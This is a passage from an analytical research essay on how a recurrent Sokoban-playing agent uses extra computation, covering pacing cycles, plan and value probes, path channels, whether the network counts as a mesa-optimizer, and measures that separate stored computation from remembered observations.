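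Extra time can also lead to a worse plan long before the state starts to drift. In one medium level, without thinking steps, the agent pushed box C part of the way, put A and B in place, and then delivered C and D on its way back. After six thinking steps, it began with B and had to walk back for A, C and D. It solved the level both times, but more slowly after the thinking steps.

The best number of thinking steps differs a lot between levels. Taufeeque and colleagues tried between 2 and 128 steps on public collections of levels, many of them larger than the training boards. Most collections benefited from two to four steps and gained nothing from more. In one set of small levels made for children, two steps raised the number solved from 53 to 57 out of 61. In another easy set, no number of steps helped. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, since they use whichever number of steps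 worked best for each collection. Long waits let the network solve some large levels it otherwise couldn't, but made it fail at least one it could otherwise solve.

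## Pacing: how the agent gains time by walking in circles

Thinking steps don't reduce the agent's reward, because the experimenters supply them. In normal play, the agent has to act at every timestep and loses 0.1 reward each time. Even so, the FAR.AI agent sometimes walks around and comes back to where it was without touching a box. It did this in the medium level described earlier, but when given six thinking steps there, it went straight to the first box.

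*Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), an early version of FAR.AI's 2024 paper, suggests that the agent walks in circles to get more time to compute, and calls this pacing. The paper measures pacing by looking for cycles, which are runs of timesteps that begin and end in the same environment state. Pushing a box away, walking round it, pushing it back and returning to the starting square takes at least ten steps, so in any shorter cycle the agent leaves the boxes where they are. The agent has no action for standing still, but it can walk into a wall, which gives a cycle of one timestep.

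Pacing might help the agent solve levels, training might reward pacing, and the network might represent its own need for time. These are separate claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### What a cycle costs

A cycle of four timesteps costs 0.4 and gives the network 12 more ticks. Solving the level earns 10. If we ignore discounting and the rewards for single boxes, the cycle pays when it raises the chance of solving the level by more than

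$$\Delta p = \frac{4 \times 0.1}{10} = 4 \text{ percentage points}$$

Discounting makes pacing more expensive, because a cycle also delays every later reward. Let $W$ be the discounted reward from a run that solves the level and $L$ the reward from one that fails. If the chance of success is $p$ without the cycle and $p'$ with it, the cycle pays when

$$\gamma^4\,[\,L + p'(W - L)\,] - 0.38 > L + p\,(W - L)$$

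As a rough example, suppose a successful run takes 30 timesteps and delivers its boxes on timesteps 8, 15, 22 and 30. A failed run delivers the first three at the same times and continues until timestep 105. With $\gamma = 0.97$, this gives $W \approx 4.5$ and $L \approx -1.2$.

| Chance of solving without the cycle | Increase needed for the cycle to pay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points |
| 25% | 8 points |
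| 50% | 11 points |
| 75% | 15 points |
| above 84% | no increase is enough |

So pacing makes sense on levels that the agent would probably fail without it. If the agent would almost certainly solve the level anyway, pacing wastes steps unless it shortens the rest of the solution by more than its own length.

Pacing on every level would reduce the agent's total reward, even without discounting. Six thinking steps raise the success rate on medium levels by 4.64 percentage points, which adds about 0.46 to the average reward, but six timesteps of pacing subtract 0.6. On unfiltered levels, the kind the network trained on, extra time can raise the success rate by at most 0.7 points, which adds 0.07. Training can therefore reinforce pacing only if the agent does it mainly on levels where it needs the time.

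The agent gets three ticks from every step, whether it walks towards its first box or in a circle. Pacing is better than walking ahead only if the agent hasn't yet computed where to go, or if its next useful move is a push that might be a mistake.

The same penalty can explain why the agent often moves too soon. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that an agent with limited computation may earn more reward on average by moving early, because it solves most levels quickly even though it sometimes gets a box stuck.

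### When the agent paces

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found 13,702 cycles on the medium validation levels, after removing those that revisit the same states as another cycle. The set has 50,000 levels, so there was about one cycle for every four levels if they ran the agent on all of them. Most cycles begin within the first five timesteps.

A plan is least complete at the start, so the timing of the cycles fits the hypothesis. But the agent also does much of its free walking before the first push, and it can close a loop much more easily while walking than while pushing boxes. We would therefore expect some concentration of cycles at the start even if they had nothing to do with planning.

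In the expanded version of the paper, the team checked the plan directly, using the probe that reads future box pushes from the hidden state. They compared timesteps inside cycles with timesteps at similar points in other levels, where the agent was not in a cycle.

| | In cycles | Outside cycles, matched by time |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the plan where the cycle begins, hard levels | 51.1% | 68.1% |
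| Gain in F1 per timestep, hard levels | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per timestep, hard levels | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |
| Gain in F1 per timestep, medium levels | 1.40 points | 0.84 points |

The matching matters because plans improve fastest early in a level, when most cycles also occur. Without it, cycles would have looked useful just because they happen early.

The first row is the most informative. The agent starts to walk in circles when its plan is unusually poor, as it should if pacing is to be worth its cost. The faster improvement adds less than it seems to, because a poor plan has more room to improve. On hard levels, the plan is 48.9 points short of a perfect score where a cycle begins and 31.9 points short at the matched timesteps. As a share of what is missing, the gains per timestep are almost the same:

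$$\frac{0.96}{48.9} \approx 2.0\%, \qquad \frac{0.60}{31.9} \approx 1.9\%$$

This is consistent with the hypothesis, because a timestep in a cycle runs the same three ticks as any other and so should improve a plan at the same rate. But the faster improvement may be another consequence of the poor starting plan, in which case it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The team matched timesteps by time but not by level difficulty. Difficult levels could cause both poor plans and aimless walking, even if the walking were useless. Comparing levels with equally poor plans, some with a cycle and some without, would address this.

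### Replacing cycles with waits

If the agent walks in circles to gain time, it should stop when it gets that time another way. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues gave the agent six thinking steps at the start of each level, about 75% of the cycles in the next five timesteps disappeared.

The smaller DRC(1,1) also paces, and about 60% of its early cycles disappear when it is given thinking steps. The team takes this lower figure as a sign that more of its cycles are accidental. They may be right, but each thinking step gives DRC(1,1) only one layer of computation, compared with nine for DRC(3,3), so some of the remaining cycles might have disappeared with more thinking steps.

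In a second experiment, the team replaced each of the 13,702 cycles, which could occur at any point in a level, with the same number of thinking steps, during which the agent waited. In 86.74% of cases, no new cycle began on the next timestep. In 82.39%, none began within a period as long as the original cycle.

They then compared what the agent did after the wait with what it had originally done after the cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the agent went through exactly the same states for at least 30 timesteps. Thirty timesteps is the median solution length in training, so the match often covers the rest of the game.

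Comparing cycles with waits gives the best evidence about what the cycles do. During a cycle, the network receives a series of boards with the agent on different squares, while during a wait it receives the same board repeatedly. If the agent usually plays on identically after either, then the walk contributed nothing beyond the time it took. The experiment also includes cycles from the middle of a level, so it is unlikely that the agent paces just because the network starts each level with an empty state.

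One weakness is that the team selected timesteps at which a cycle had in fact occurred. If the agent chooses its moves partly at random, some of these cycles were bad luck and would have disappeared on a second attempt even without a wait. Training encourages a little randomness through an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over several actions. However, the identical play afterwards limits how random the policy can be. If the agent repeats each move with probability $q$, independently of the others, it repeats 30 moves in at least 60% of levels only if

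$$q^{30} \geq 0.6, \qquad \text{so} \quad q \geq 0.983$$

That leaves less than a 2% chance of a different move per timestep, which is far too low to make random loops common. The policy could still be more random while the plan is unfinished, which is when most cycles begin. One could measure how many cycles disappear by chance with a control that restarts the agent from the beginning of each cycle without any wait.

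Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) describe the agent as if it were "buying time" in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a shorter account for a general audience. They conclude from the 82.39% figure that the network uses cycles to form a plan. The figure alone shows only that the agent no longer needs the cycle once the same amount of time has passed. But the plan also improves during cycles, and the two findings together make the conclusion reasonable.

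The network could use that time to search through alternatives, or to process the board more deeply, as a larger feedforward network does in a single pass. In either case, waiting would help the agent as much as walking in circles, so we have to examine the network's mechanism to tell which it is doing.

Pacing probably also helps the agent solve levels, since thinking steps help and a cycle provides the same computation. But no experiment has measured how many fewer levels the agent would solve without pacing. One could forbid any move that leads back to an earlier state, as long as another move is available, and compare solve rates on levels where the agent normally paces. A shortest solution never visits the same state twice, so this rule wouldn't make any level impossible.

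### A cheaper way to wait

In the expanded version, the team also changed the penalty for waiting by retraining the network with a fifth action, a NOOP, which leaves the environment as it is. The penalty for a move was still 0.1, and the penalty for a NOOP was between 0.05 and 0.1 depending on the run. They used three random seeds and trained for 800 million timesteps.

The agents replaced cycle steps with NOOPs. This suggests that the cycles weren't only navigation errors, because the agents would have no reason to replace errors with an action that goes nowhere. The combined number of cycle steps and NOOPs stayed about constant even though the penalty for waiting was halved, which suggests that the amount of waiting depends more on how long planning takes than on small changes in the penalty.

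The solve rate, however, fell from 70% to 60%. The agents spent about as much time waiting as before, so a lack of time doesn't easily explain the drop. Halving the NOOP penalty may have contributed by reducing the points an agent loses when it fails. An agent that stands still for 105 timesteps loses 5.25 points instead of 10.5. Early in training, when the agent solves few levels, this could slow learning by making it more attractive to do nothing than to try. The drop could also come from unstable training, since the experiment used three seeds and less than half the usual amount of training.

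Guez and colleagues list five actions for Sokoban when they describe one of their comparison agents, so DeepMind's agents may also have had a NOOP action. If so, they would be a useful comparison, because they could have gained time without walking in circles. Guez and colleagues report forced waits but not how often their agents chose to wait.

The NOOP experiment comes closest to testing whether training rewards pacing. It shows that training can move the agent from one form of waiting to another. This is weaker than showing that the benefit of waiting outweighs its penalty, because an agent with a useless habit of waiting would also do better by switching to a form with a smaller penalty. The penalty calculation makes it plausible that training rewards pacing, given that the agent paces when its plan is poor. A more direct test would raise the penalty for every timestep and check whether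 cycles disappear first from levels where extra time doesn't improve the result.

### Loops with other causes

Some cycles are surely accidents. A quarter of the early ones still occur when the network is given six thinking steps, and a trained network may still make pointless moves. The ResNet could provide a base rate, because it has no memory and any loops it makes must have a cause other than gaining time to compute. If it walks in loops nearly as often as the DRC network on equally difficult levels, much of what looks like pacing is probably bad navigation.

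An agent may also circle because it has nothing left to do. In the level described earlier, for example, it blocks the way for box B, delivers two other boxes and then mostly stays where it is. Such behaviour can produce many cycles unrelated to gaining time for a solution. It probably doesn't account for most of the recorded cycles, though, because most begin within the first five timesteps, and few levels can be lost that early.

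Dithering is harder to rule out. One toy level has two equally good walking routes, so the agent gains nothing by starting to the right and then switching, and it incurs a penalty of 0.6. It had enough of a plan to start walking, but turned round when it came to favour the other route.

Dithering between plans would produce most of the same results as pacing to gain time. It should occur early, while competing plans are both still active. The probe should do badly then, because it can't yet predict which plan the agent will follow, and its score should rise once one plan wins. Making the agent wait would remove the dithering, because one plan would win before the agent moved. The agent might then play exactly as it did after the original cycle.

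The NOOP experiment is evidence against dithering as the whole explanation. A dithering agent follows whichever route it currently favors, so it should keep walking even when a NOOP is available. If an agent stands still while its plans compete, it is waiting, whatever the reason its plan is unfinished. But the agents in this experiment were trained with a NOOP from the start, and the original agent, which never had one, may still dither.

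The path channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified in 2025 would allow a direct test of whether the agent is pacing or dithering. While the agent walks away from its starting square, one could check whether the agent-movement channels contain a route to a box in that direction. If they do, and the route disappears just before the agent turns round, the agent was dithering. If they contain no such route, it was walking without a destination, and pacing is the better description.

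Pacing and dithering can overlap. A dithering agent still gets three ticks per timestep, so its detour can help on a level where the first plan was bad. The difference is whether training favoured the detour for the time it provides or failed to remove it.

### Whether the network represents its need for time

In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues summarise the earlier work as showing that the policy "seeks test-time compute when needed". The phrase suggests that the agent waits because something in the network registers that the plan isn't ready, which is a stronger claim than that the agent waits and then plays better.

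The FAR.AI team also trained a pacing probe, which reads the hidden state and predicts whether the agent is in a cycle. It reached an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always predicts a cycle. The team concludes that the network does not seem to represent whether the agent is in a cycle.

The score of the constant probe also tells us how common cycles were in the data. Such a probe finds every timestep in a cycle, and its precision equals their share $b$ of all timesteps, so

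$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{1+b} = 0.128, \qquad b \approx 6.8\%$$

With so few positive examples, 31.0% is a poor score but well above the baseline, so the state contains at least some information about cycles.

There are two reasons not to read much into the low score. The training data for the team's probes left out the first five timesteps of each level, when most cycles begin, so the pacing probe probably learned mainly from less typical cycles. The label is also not quite right, because it depends on whether the agent will later return to the same state, and a network could represent that its plan is incomplete without predicting that return.

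The agent's failures are better evidence against a reliable signal. With six free thinking steps, it solves 6.87% of medium levels that it fails without them. On many of these, a short walk in circles would presumably have given the agent enough time and lost it only a fraction of the reward at stake, but it moved on. The agent that Bush and colleagues trained did even worse on their corridor levels, failing all of them without a wait. Those levels were handmade and unlike most training levels, so a signal that works in ordinary play might have failed there.

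The agent could also pace without any such signal. The network reads its next move from the arrow at the agent's square. If no route has reached that square yet, the remaining activations there may be weak and change from one tick to the next, so the agent wanders until a route arrives. Training would only have to make it wander instead of pushing a box. This is a guess, but it would explain why the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, yet fails to pace on many levels where it should.

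To look for a real signal that the agent needs more time to compute, one could sort levels by whether thinking steps turn a failure into a success, and train a probe to predict this from the hidden state after the first timestep. If the probe worked, one could then add its direction to the hidden state on an easy level and see whether the agent starts to pace.

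## Whether the state also stores judgements of value

A network that stored an estimate of how good its plan is could use the estimate to decide when to wait. The estimate would also be stored computation, because in Sokoban the board determines the value of every plan. But an agent can carry a route from one timestep to the next without estimating its quality, so finding path channels doesn't show whether the state holds such estimates.

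There are two kinds of estimate to look for. A *route value* is the discounted reward $G(\rho)$ that the agent would collect by following a particular route $\rho$. An agent with two candidate routes needs two such numbers. The critic, the output branch that estimates the reward still to come, produces only one:

$$V(s_t) \approx \text{average of } \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The critic's output is a forecast for whatever the agent will do, so it can't rank the routes in the state. Training uses it to measure whether actions turned out better than expected. Nothing connects this output back to the recurrent layers, so only the information it is computed from, and not the output itself, can affect a move or reach the next timestep.

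Suppose a level's last box can reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. If each square takes one push and we ignore walking, the short route is worth about 8.5 points and the long one about 6.5. An agent that compares plans works out both values and takes the short route. An agent that only repairs plans forms one route and changes it where something blocks it, so if it forms the long route first, it keeps it. Both agents would abandon a route that runs into a wall, so we can't distinguish them by looking at abandoned dead ends. Seeing the agent give up a working route for a better one would be more informative.

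### What counts as planning, and what counts as search

Guez and colleagues avoided the question by defining planning through behaviour. They expected a planning agent to learn from little data, cope with many different situations and play better when given more time. They expected it to cope with different situations because a simple function can hardly predict the value of every chess position, while a planning algorithm can work out its prediction by searching from the current position. An agent could pass all three tests without storing a value for any plan.

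Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: the agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. They dropped the usual requirement that the agent have an explicit world model, since a model-free agent would fail it by definition. Their probes support the claim that the agent forms plans, and their interventions support the claim that it acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, consisting of decoded maps in which the agent replaces an impossible route with a longer one or sends a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative and "suggestive".

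A repairing agent could produce most of these maps. The interventions that sent boxes the long way round don't rule one out either, because they suppressed the short route at every timestep and so removed the choice. Bush and colleagues compare the process to parallelized bidirectional search, where "parallel" means that the network extends many parts of its plan at once. Those parts can be paths for two different boxes, which need not be alternatives to each other.

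Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define search more narrowly, as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. The plans may be partial, and the evaluation may use rules of thumb. The team concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not do this. They saw the network's plan change over time. In one level, the box probe first predicted that the fourth box would go down and right, and later predicted something else. But they did not find two plans present at the same time, or a mechanism that compares plans by value.

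Evidence from the path channels has since overturned the finding about simultaneous plans. In the level with two equally good routes, both are active in the hidden state until one suppresses the other. The 2024 probe was unlikely to detect this because it gives one answer per square and was trained on what the agent eventually did, so the losing route counted as an error. Its training data also left out the early timesteps, when the two routes compete. It remains unclear whether the network chooses between such routes by their value.

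### The value probe

To look for values, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the critic's output from the hidden state. They scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the output that a probe accounts for. The ranges cover the three layers:

| What the probe reads | Numbers per layer | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| The whole board | 6,400 | 97.7–99.7% |
| Averages over the board | 64 | 95.2–99.5% |
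| One square | 64 | 41.0–79.2% |

A high score for the whole board is unsurprising, at least in layer 3, because the critic computes its output from that layer. The row for averages is more interesting. Averaging removes all information about where things are, and the probe hardly gets worse. With $A_c(p)$ for the activation of channel $c$ at square $p$, such a probe computes

$$\hat V = b + \sum_c w_c \cdot \frac{1}{100} \sum_p A_c(p)$$

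If a path channel is close to 1 on the squares of a route and close to 0 elsewhere, the inner sum is approximately the number of squares on the route. The team therefore thinks the probe is indirectly counting the squares that the agent will step on. Each remaining step has a penalty of 0.1 and delays the rewards, so this count almost determines the value.

In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the critic itself likely counts active squares in the path channels. This is a conjecture, and they report no test of it. Counting squares can't be the whole method, because a level with a hopelessly stuck box may have hardly any active squares left. By the count alone, it would look almost finished. Its actual value is close to

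$$\frac{-0.1}{1 - 0.97} \approx -3.3$$

since the agent keeps paying the penalty until time runs out. The critic would at least have to combine the count with the number of unsolved targets, which it could get from the channels that mark targets and boxes. One could test the conjecture by writing a few extra arrows on squares far from the agent and checking whether the critic's output falls by a predictable amount for each arrow.

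The single-square probes could have revealed route values by giving higher readings for squares on a good route than for squares on a bad one. The team plotted the readings and found no such pattern. A probe can predict the critic's output from one square even if that square doesn't hold the value of any route through it, because pool-and-inject sends summaries of the whole board to every square.

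This negative result seems weak, though. At any given timestep, all 100 squares had the same label, the critic's single output. The training data therefore included no two routes labelled with different values, and training favoured information that is the same everywhere. A probe for route values needs labels for routes, which one could get by forcing the agent along each candidate route in a copy of the level and recording the reward.

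### Path strength as a Q-function

The 2025 paper looks for value in the path channels themselves. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the value of taking action $a$ in position $x$ and playing well afterwards:

$$Q^*(x, a) = r(x, a) + \gamma \max_b Q^*(T(x, a), b)$$

$Q^*$ assigns a number to each action in each state, and an agent that knew it would take the action with the highest number. A box-movement channel similarly assigns a number to a box's square and a direction to push it. Targets add positive activation to these channels, and obstacles add negative activation. The extension kernels spread both along the path, and where two directions compete, the winner-takes-all mechanism keeps the stronger one. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the activations are analogous to a value function, since their strength determines which path the network keeps and when it backs out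 of one.

The likeness is closest when a path grows backward from a target. A standard way to compute $Q^*$ is to start from a guess and apply the equation repeatedly, so that each pass carries the reward one step further back from the goal. The backward kernels similarly move activation one square at a time from the target towards the box.

But the equation also subtracts 0.1 and multiplies by 0.97 at every step, which is why the 13-square route scores two points below the 7-square one. The path channels have no counterpart to this. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the channels' activations "do not capture plan length at all". That may be slightly too strong, because activations fade over long distances on very large boards, which closely resembles discounting. On ordinary boards, however, fading doesn't seem to make the network rank finished routes by length.

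$Q^*$ depends only on what happens after an action, while forward extension also strengthens an arrow because of the path that leads up to it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the effective value of a plan as an equilibrium that the squares along it reach together. $Q^*$ also accounts for the whole board, so a push that delivers one box but traps another has a low value, whereas the path channels handle each box separately. Each layer also has its own version of the plan and its strengths.

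A chess player can be certain that a sequence of moves is possible and equally certain that it loses. Path channels have no obvious way to keep a fully worked-out route together with the judgement that it is poor, because the same activation indicates both whether a route is part of the plan and how it compares with competing routes. If the network comes to rate a route poorly, the route's activations fade.

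The state carries the strengths of competing routes from one timestep to the next, so it stores a useful preference between them, whether or not that preference measures anything about reward.

### Why short routes usually win

If the strengths don't depend on path length, they can't explain why the agent normally takes short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the short routes to timing, since a short path usually connects first.

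The earlier experiment in which they wrote a 13-square route and a 7-square route into the starting state supports this. The network chose the long route when both were equally close to completion and the short route when the short one had fewer arrows missing, as one would expect of a race. An agent that compared values would have chosen the short route by a wide margin both times. The long route had higher activation because of straight extension, so the shape of the routes probably explains the first choice.

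The experiment used one level and a state the network would be unlikely to reach on its own, so it can't show how often the network makes such choices in normal play. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network assesses the length of finished routes.

Taking the first route that connects is a legitimate way to search. The textbook algorithm breadth-first search extends all paths one step at a time and returns the first that reaches the goal. When all steps are the same length, this path is guaranteed to be the shortest, and the algorithm never assigns a value to any path. A strict reading of the 2024 definition would rule out breadth-first search. If arriving first counts as a form of evaluation, the Sokoban network probably does perform a rough search, which is biased towards straight lines and can withdraw a failed path.

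The 2025 paper uses a different checklist, which requires a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for choosing what to explore next, and a value function for choosing the final plan. For A\*, the value function is the actual length of the finished path, which the network's strengths leave out. When Taufeeque and colleagues published the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, its title no longer mentioned a value function, and the abstract described the kernels as "part of a learned transition model". A change of title is weak evidence, but the transition model is the better-supported of the two claims.

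### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. Training is an optimiser because it adjusts the weights to obtain more reward. The worry is that it might produce a second optimiser inside the network, with a goal that differs from the reward. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the concept in 2019, when there were no known examples.

In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque and colleagues called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer. They go further in their 2025 paper, where they claim to settle whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. Some researchers had argued that transformers perform a kind of linear regression on their input and so optimise a regression loss, but Taufeeque and colleagues consider this "hardly agentic behavior". Their own example is the Sokoban network's planning process and learned value function.

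The case for the claim is good. Given a new arrangement of walls, boxes and targets, the network constructs a way to get the boxes onto the targets and withdraws paths that fail. It does this on boards larger than any in training, and when experimenters stop steering it along a bad route, it usually finds a better one. This behaviour is hard to describe briefly without mentioning a goal. The goal also seems to differ from the training reward, which the concept of a goal allows. Training penalises every timestep, but the path strengths contain no such penalty. The difference is normally harmless because short routes connect first, but it became visible when the experimenters gave the long route a head start.

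The main objection is that nobody has found an objective in the network separate from the rules that extend and cancel paths. Targets start paths, walls stop them, and stronger paths suppress weaker ones. These rules could produce everything described in the last paragraph without any part of the network scoring an outcome. The level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target is consistent with this explanation. That plan would get a low score on any measure based on the number of solved targets, and the agent has plenty of time to discover this.

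The argument about a different goal is also circular, because a missing step penalty is a difference between the network's values and the reward only if path strengths are values. If path strengths only decide which path wins a race, there is no value function for the penalty to be missing from.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about FAR.AI work from early 2023, describes a simpler network that solves mazes without loops. Only one path connects any two points in such a maze, so the network has no alternative solutions to compare. It spreads positive and negative marks along the corridors. At a junction, it passes on a negative mark if all the incoming marks are negative, and a positive one if any is positive. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to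 reveal much about more capable mesa-optimizers.

A mesa-optimizer, loosely defined, is a system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning, and the Sokoban network fits this definition well. A stricter definition requires the system to search through alternatives and score them against an objective that it represents. The evidence so far leans slightly against the network meeting this stricter definition. The FAR.AI team has called the network a mesa-optimizer but has also doubted that it searches, and these two positions are consistent only under the loose definition. Much of the team's disagreement with Bush and colleagues is also about definitions. Both groups find a plan that grows from both ends, changes when it meets an obstacle and controls the agent's moves, and they differ mainly over how much comparison "evaluation" requires.

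### A test that could find route values

No definition can settle the factual question of whether a route's strength depends on how much reward it would bring, apart from how quickly it connects. One could test this with levels in which a box has two open routes of the same length and shape, one of which makes the level unsolvable. Mirrored copies of each level would cancel out built-in preferences, such as the one for "down" over "right". If the network chose the harmless route no more often than chance, a route's strength would probably depend on how quickly it connects and not on the reward it would bring.

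If it did better than chance, one could record the strength $S$ of each route just before the competition ends and fit

$$S = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 u + \beta_3 G$$

where $t$ is the tick at which the route connects, $u$ is its number of turns and $G$ is the reward the agent collects when forced to follow it. For this fit, one would also need levels in which the routes differ in length and shape. A clearly positive $\beta_3$ would mean that strength reflects reward beyond what speed and shape explain.

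In the corridor levels that Bush and colleagues built, the plan changed when a path from the far box reached the corridor's entrance. A network can respond to such a local conflict without estimating value. A better test would use a level where the bad route collides with no other path but leaves the agent on the wrong side of a box, unable to walk round to the next box. If the strength of that route still fell, and rose again when the experimenters opened a gap in a distant wall, the network would have to be taking the consequences into account. Repeating the measurement with an empty starting state would then show whether the network had stored this judgement or worked it out within the timestep.

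## Telling stored computation from remembered observations when an agent needs both

A Sokoban agent can see the whole board, but in most tasks some information is out of view. A delivery robot can't see back around a corner it has turned, and a card player can't look through the discard pile again. In such tasks, the hidden state has to store past observations as well as unfinished plans.

An invented maze helps to separate stored computation from remembered observations. The agent passes six junctions, turning left or right at each, and sees a map of the whole maze at every timestep. It also sees a red or blue light, but only at the first timestep, and the light's colour indicates which of two exits has the reward. The routes to the two exits first differ at the fourth turn. (If they differed at the first, the agent could infer the colour from its own position after one move and would no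 longer need to remember it.) The agent therefore has to remember one bit, the colour, and work out a route of six moves.

### What a state adds when it adds no information

Information theory measures uncertainty about a quantity $Y$ by its entropy $H(Y)$, in bits, and writes $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty that remains once we know $X$. Suppose the mazes vary so that all 64 possible routes are equally common. Then:

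| What we know | Uncertainty about the right route |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 bits |
| The colour | 6 bits |
| The map | 1 bit |
| The map and the colour | 0 bits |

The agent can work out five of the route's six bits from the map, which is always in view. A state that holds the finished route contains all six, but there is only one that the agent couldn't work out again.

A trained network's state is a function of the observations so far, $x_{1:t}$, because its weights and its starting state are fixed. Shannon's mutual information, $I(Y; X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, never increases when we apply a function to the data, so for any feature $Y$

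$$I(Y; s_t) \le I(Y; x_{1:t})$$

In Sokoban, the current board determines the best plan, apart from ties, so a stored plan adds zero bits of information to the board. The plan is still useful to an agent with limited computation, because working it out from the board takes computation. Similarly, a chess player who analyzes a position for ten minutes gains no information in this sense, but the analysis can help them choose a move.

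Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop this assumption. Their example is an encrypted message, which has as much Shannon information as the plain text, although hardly anyone can use it. They choose a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted models and define

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

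Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the model $f$ assigns to the true value of $Y$ after receiving $X$, and $\varnothing$ means it receives nothing. The usable information is how much $X$ helps the best permitted model predict $Y$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every model, this equals Shannon's measure. For linear models with Gaussian errors, it is proportional to $R^2$, so the $R^2$ scores of the Sokoban value probes already measured usable information.

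Computation can create usable information. Suppose we give a linear probe the colour of the light and the side on which the red exit lies, which together determine the fourth turn in the maze. Red means "left" in half of the mazes and "right" in the other half, so neither fact helps without the other, and a linear probe can't combine them. It can only give each turn a probability of one half, so it gets 0 bits of usable information. Once the network has worked out the turn and stored it in a single activation, a linear probe can read the full bit from that activation.

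*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what one variable adds to another. Applied to a state and the current observation, it becomes

$$I_{\mathcal V}(s_t \to Y \mid x_t) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid x_t) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid x_t, s_t)$$

Assume that a linear probe can't read any turn from the raw map. At the start of the maze, with the light already off, the state then adds the following to the current observation:

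| Feature | Bits added, any model | Bits added, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| First three turns, already worked out | 0 | 3 |
| Colour of the light | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth turn, while the state holds only the colour | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth turn, already worked out | 1 | 1 |

The first three turns are pure stored computation, and the colour is a pure remembered observation. The fourth turn is a mixture, because no observation ever showed it, but after an erasure the agent can't recover it from the map and has to rely on memory.

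The linear column is fairly easy to measure, and Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from samples if the family of models isn't too complex. The other column is harder to measure because when a large probe fails to find a feature in the current observation, the feature may be missing or just difficult to compute. A better test, if a simulator is available, is to hold everything visible fixed, change what is hidden, and check whether the right value of the feature changes. Neither column shows whether the network carried the feature over or computed it within the timestep, so the comparison with an empty starting state is still necessary.

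### Beliefs and commitments

Suppose the light flashes at each of the first three timesteps, and each flash has the right colour with probability 0.8. A red flash multiplies the odds of red by four, and a blue flash divides them by four. After red, red and blue, the odds of red are 4 to 1. The agent's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each possible hidden situation, given everything it has observed and done. Here, its belief is 80% red.

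One agent could store the three flashes and work out the odds when it reaches the fourth junction. Another could update the odds after each flash and store only those. If we erase their states, both have to guess. If we then show them a list of the flashes, both can recover, though the first has to store the list again and the second has to recalculate the odds. So a belief, such as these odds, is memory when we compare it with the current observation, but stored computation when we compare it with a full record of the past. It seems best to say which comparison we mean, since nothing about the activations makes either one correct.

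A belief also leaves out details such as the order of the flashes. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) proposes that a recurrent policy's hidden state keeps only the part of the belief on which the best action depends, rather than tracking the whole belief, as is usually assumed. The paper derives this for policies whose memory update has a particular, roughly linear form. The agent's memory needs then depend on the decisions it has left. In the flashing maze, it needs the odds while more flashes may come, but afterwards it only needs to know which colour is more likely.

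An agent that commits to one of two equally good plans poses a different difficulty. While the plans remain equally good, the current observation doesn't determine which one the agent chose, so the agent's state holds one bit of Shannon information that the observation doesn't, just as it does when the agent remembers the colour of the light.

Remembered observations and stored commitments differ in how much reward the agent loses by forgetting them. An agent with unlimited computation that forgets the colour gets the reward half the time. If it forgets its commitment, it picks a route again and loses nothing, provided it doesn't keep forgetting and turn back every few steps. A commitment is information about the agent and not about the maze, so it still seems reasonable to count it as stored computation, although a test based only on dependence on the past will classify it as memory. Measuring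 the reward as well as the behaviour separates the two. There are exceptions. If a partner has seen the agent set off to the left and moved out of the way, for example, the choice is now a fact about the world that the agent has to remember.

### Tests on the maze

Several experiments could separate the colour from the route, and researchers have already run some of them in other settings.

| Test | Effect on the remembered colour | Effect on the stored route | Status |
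|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the current view | No gain, and it may fade | The network can finish it | Done in Sokoban, where there is no cue |
| Show one view after different histories | Varies with the light | Varies with the time available | Proposal |
| Move the state into another episode | Still useful in a new maze | Wrong in a new maze | Done within one building; the move to a new maze is a proposal |
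| Compare probes on the view, the history and the state | Missing from the view | A strong enough probe can find the shared turns in the view | Done for the view and the state; adding the history is a proposal |
| Change the maze midway | Stays valid | Becomes outdated | Done on ten Sokoban levels |
| Retrain with the state reset at every timestep | The agent guesses, however much it computes | Enough computation makes up for the loss | Done in Sokoban and in fully visible mazes |

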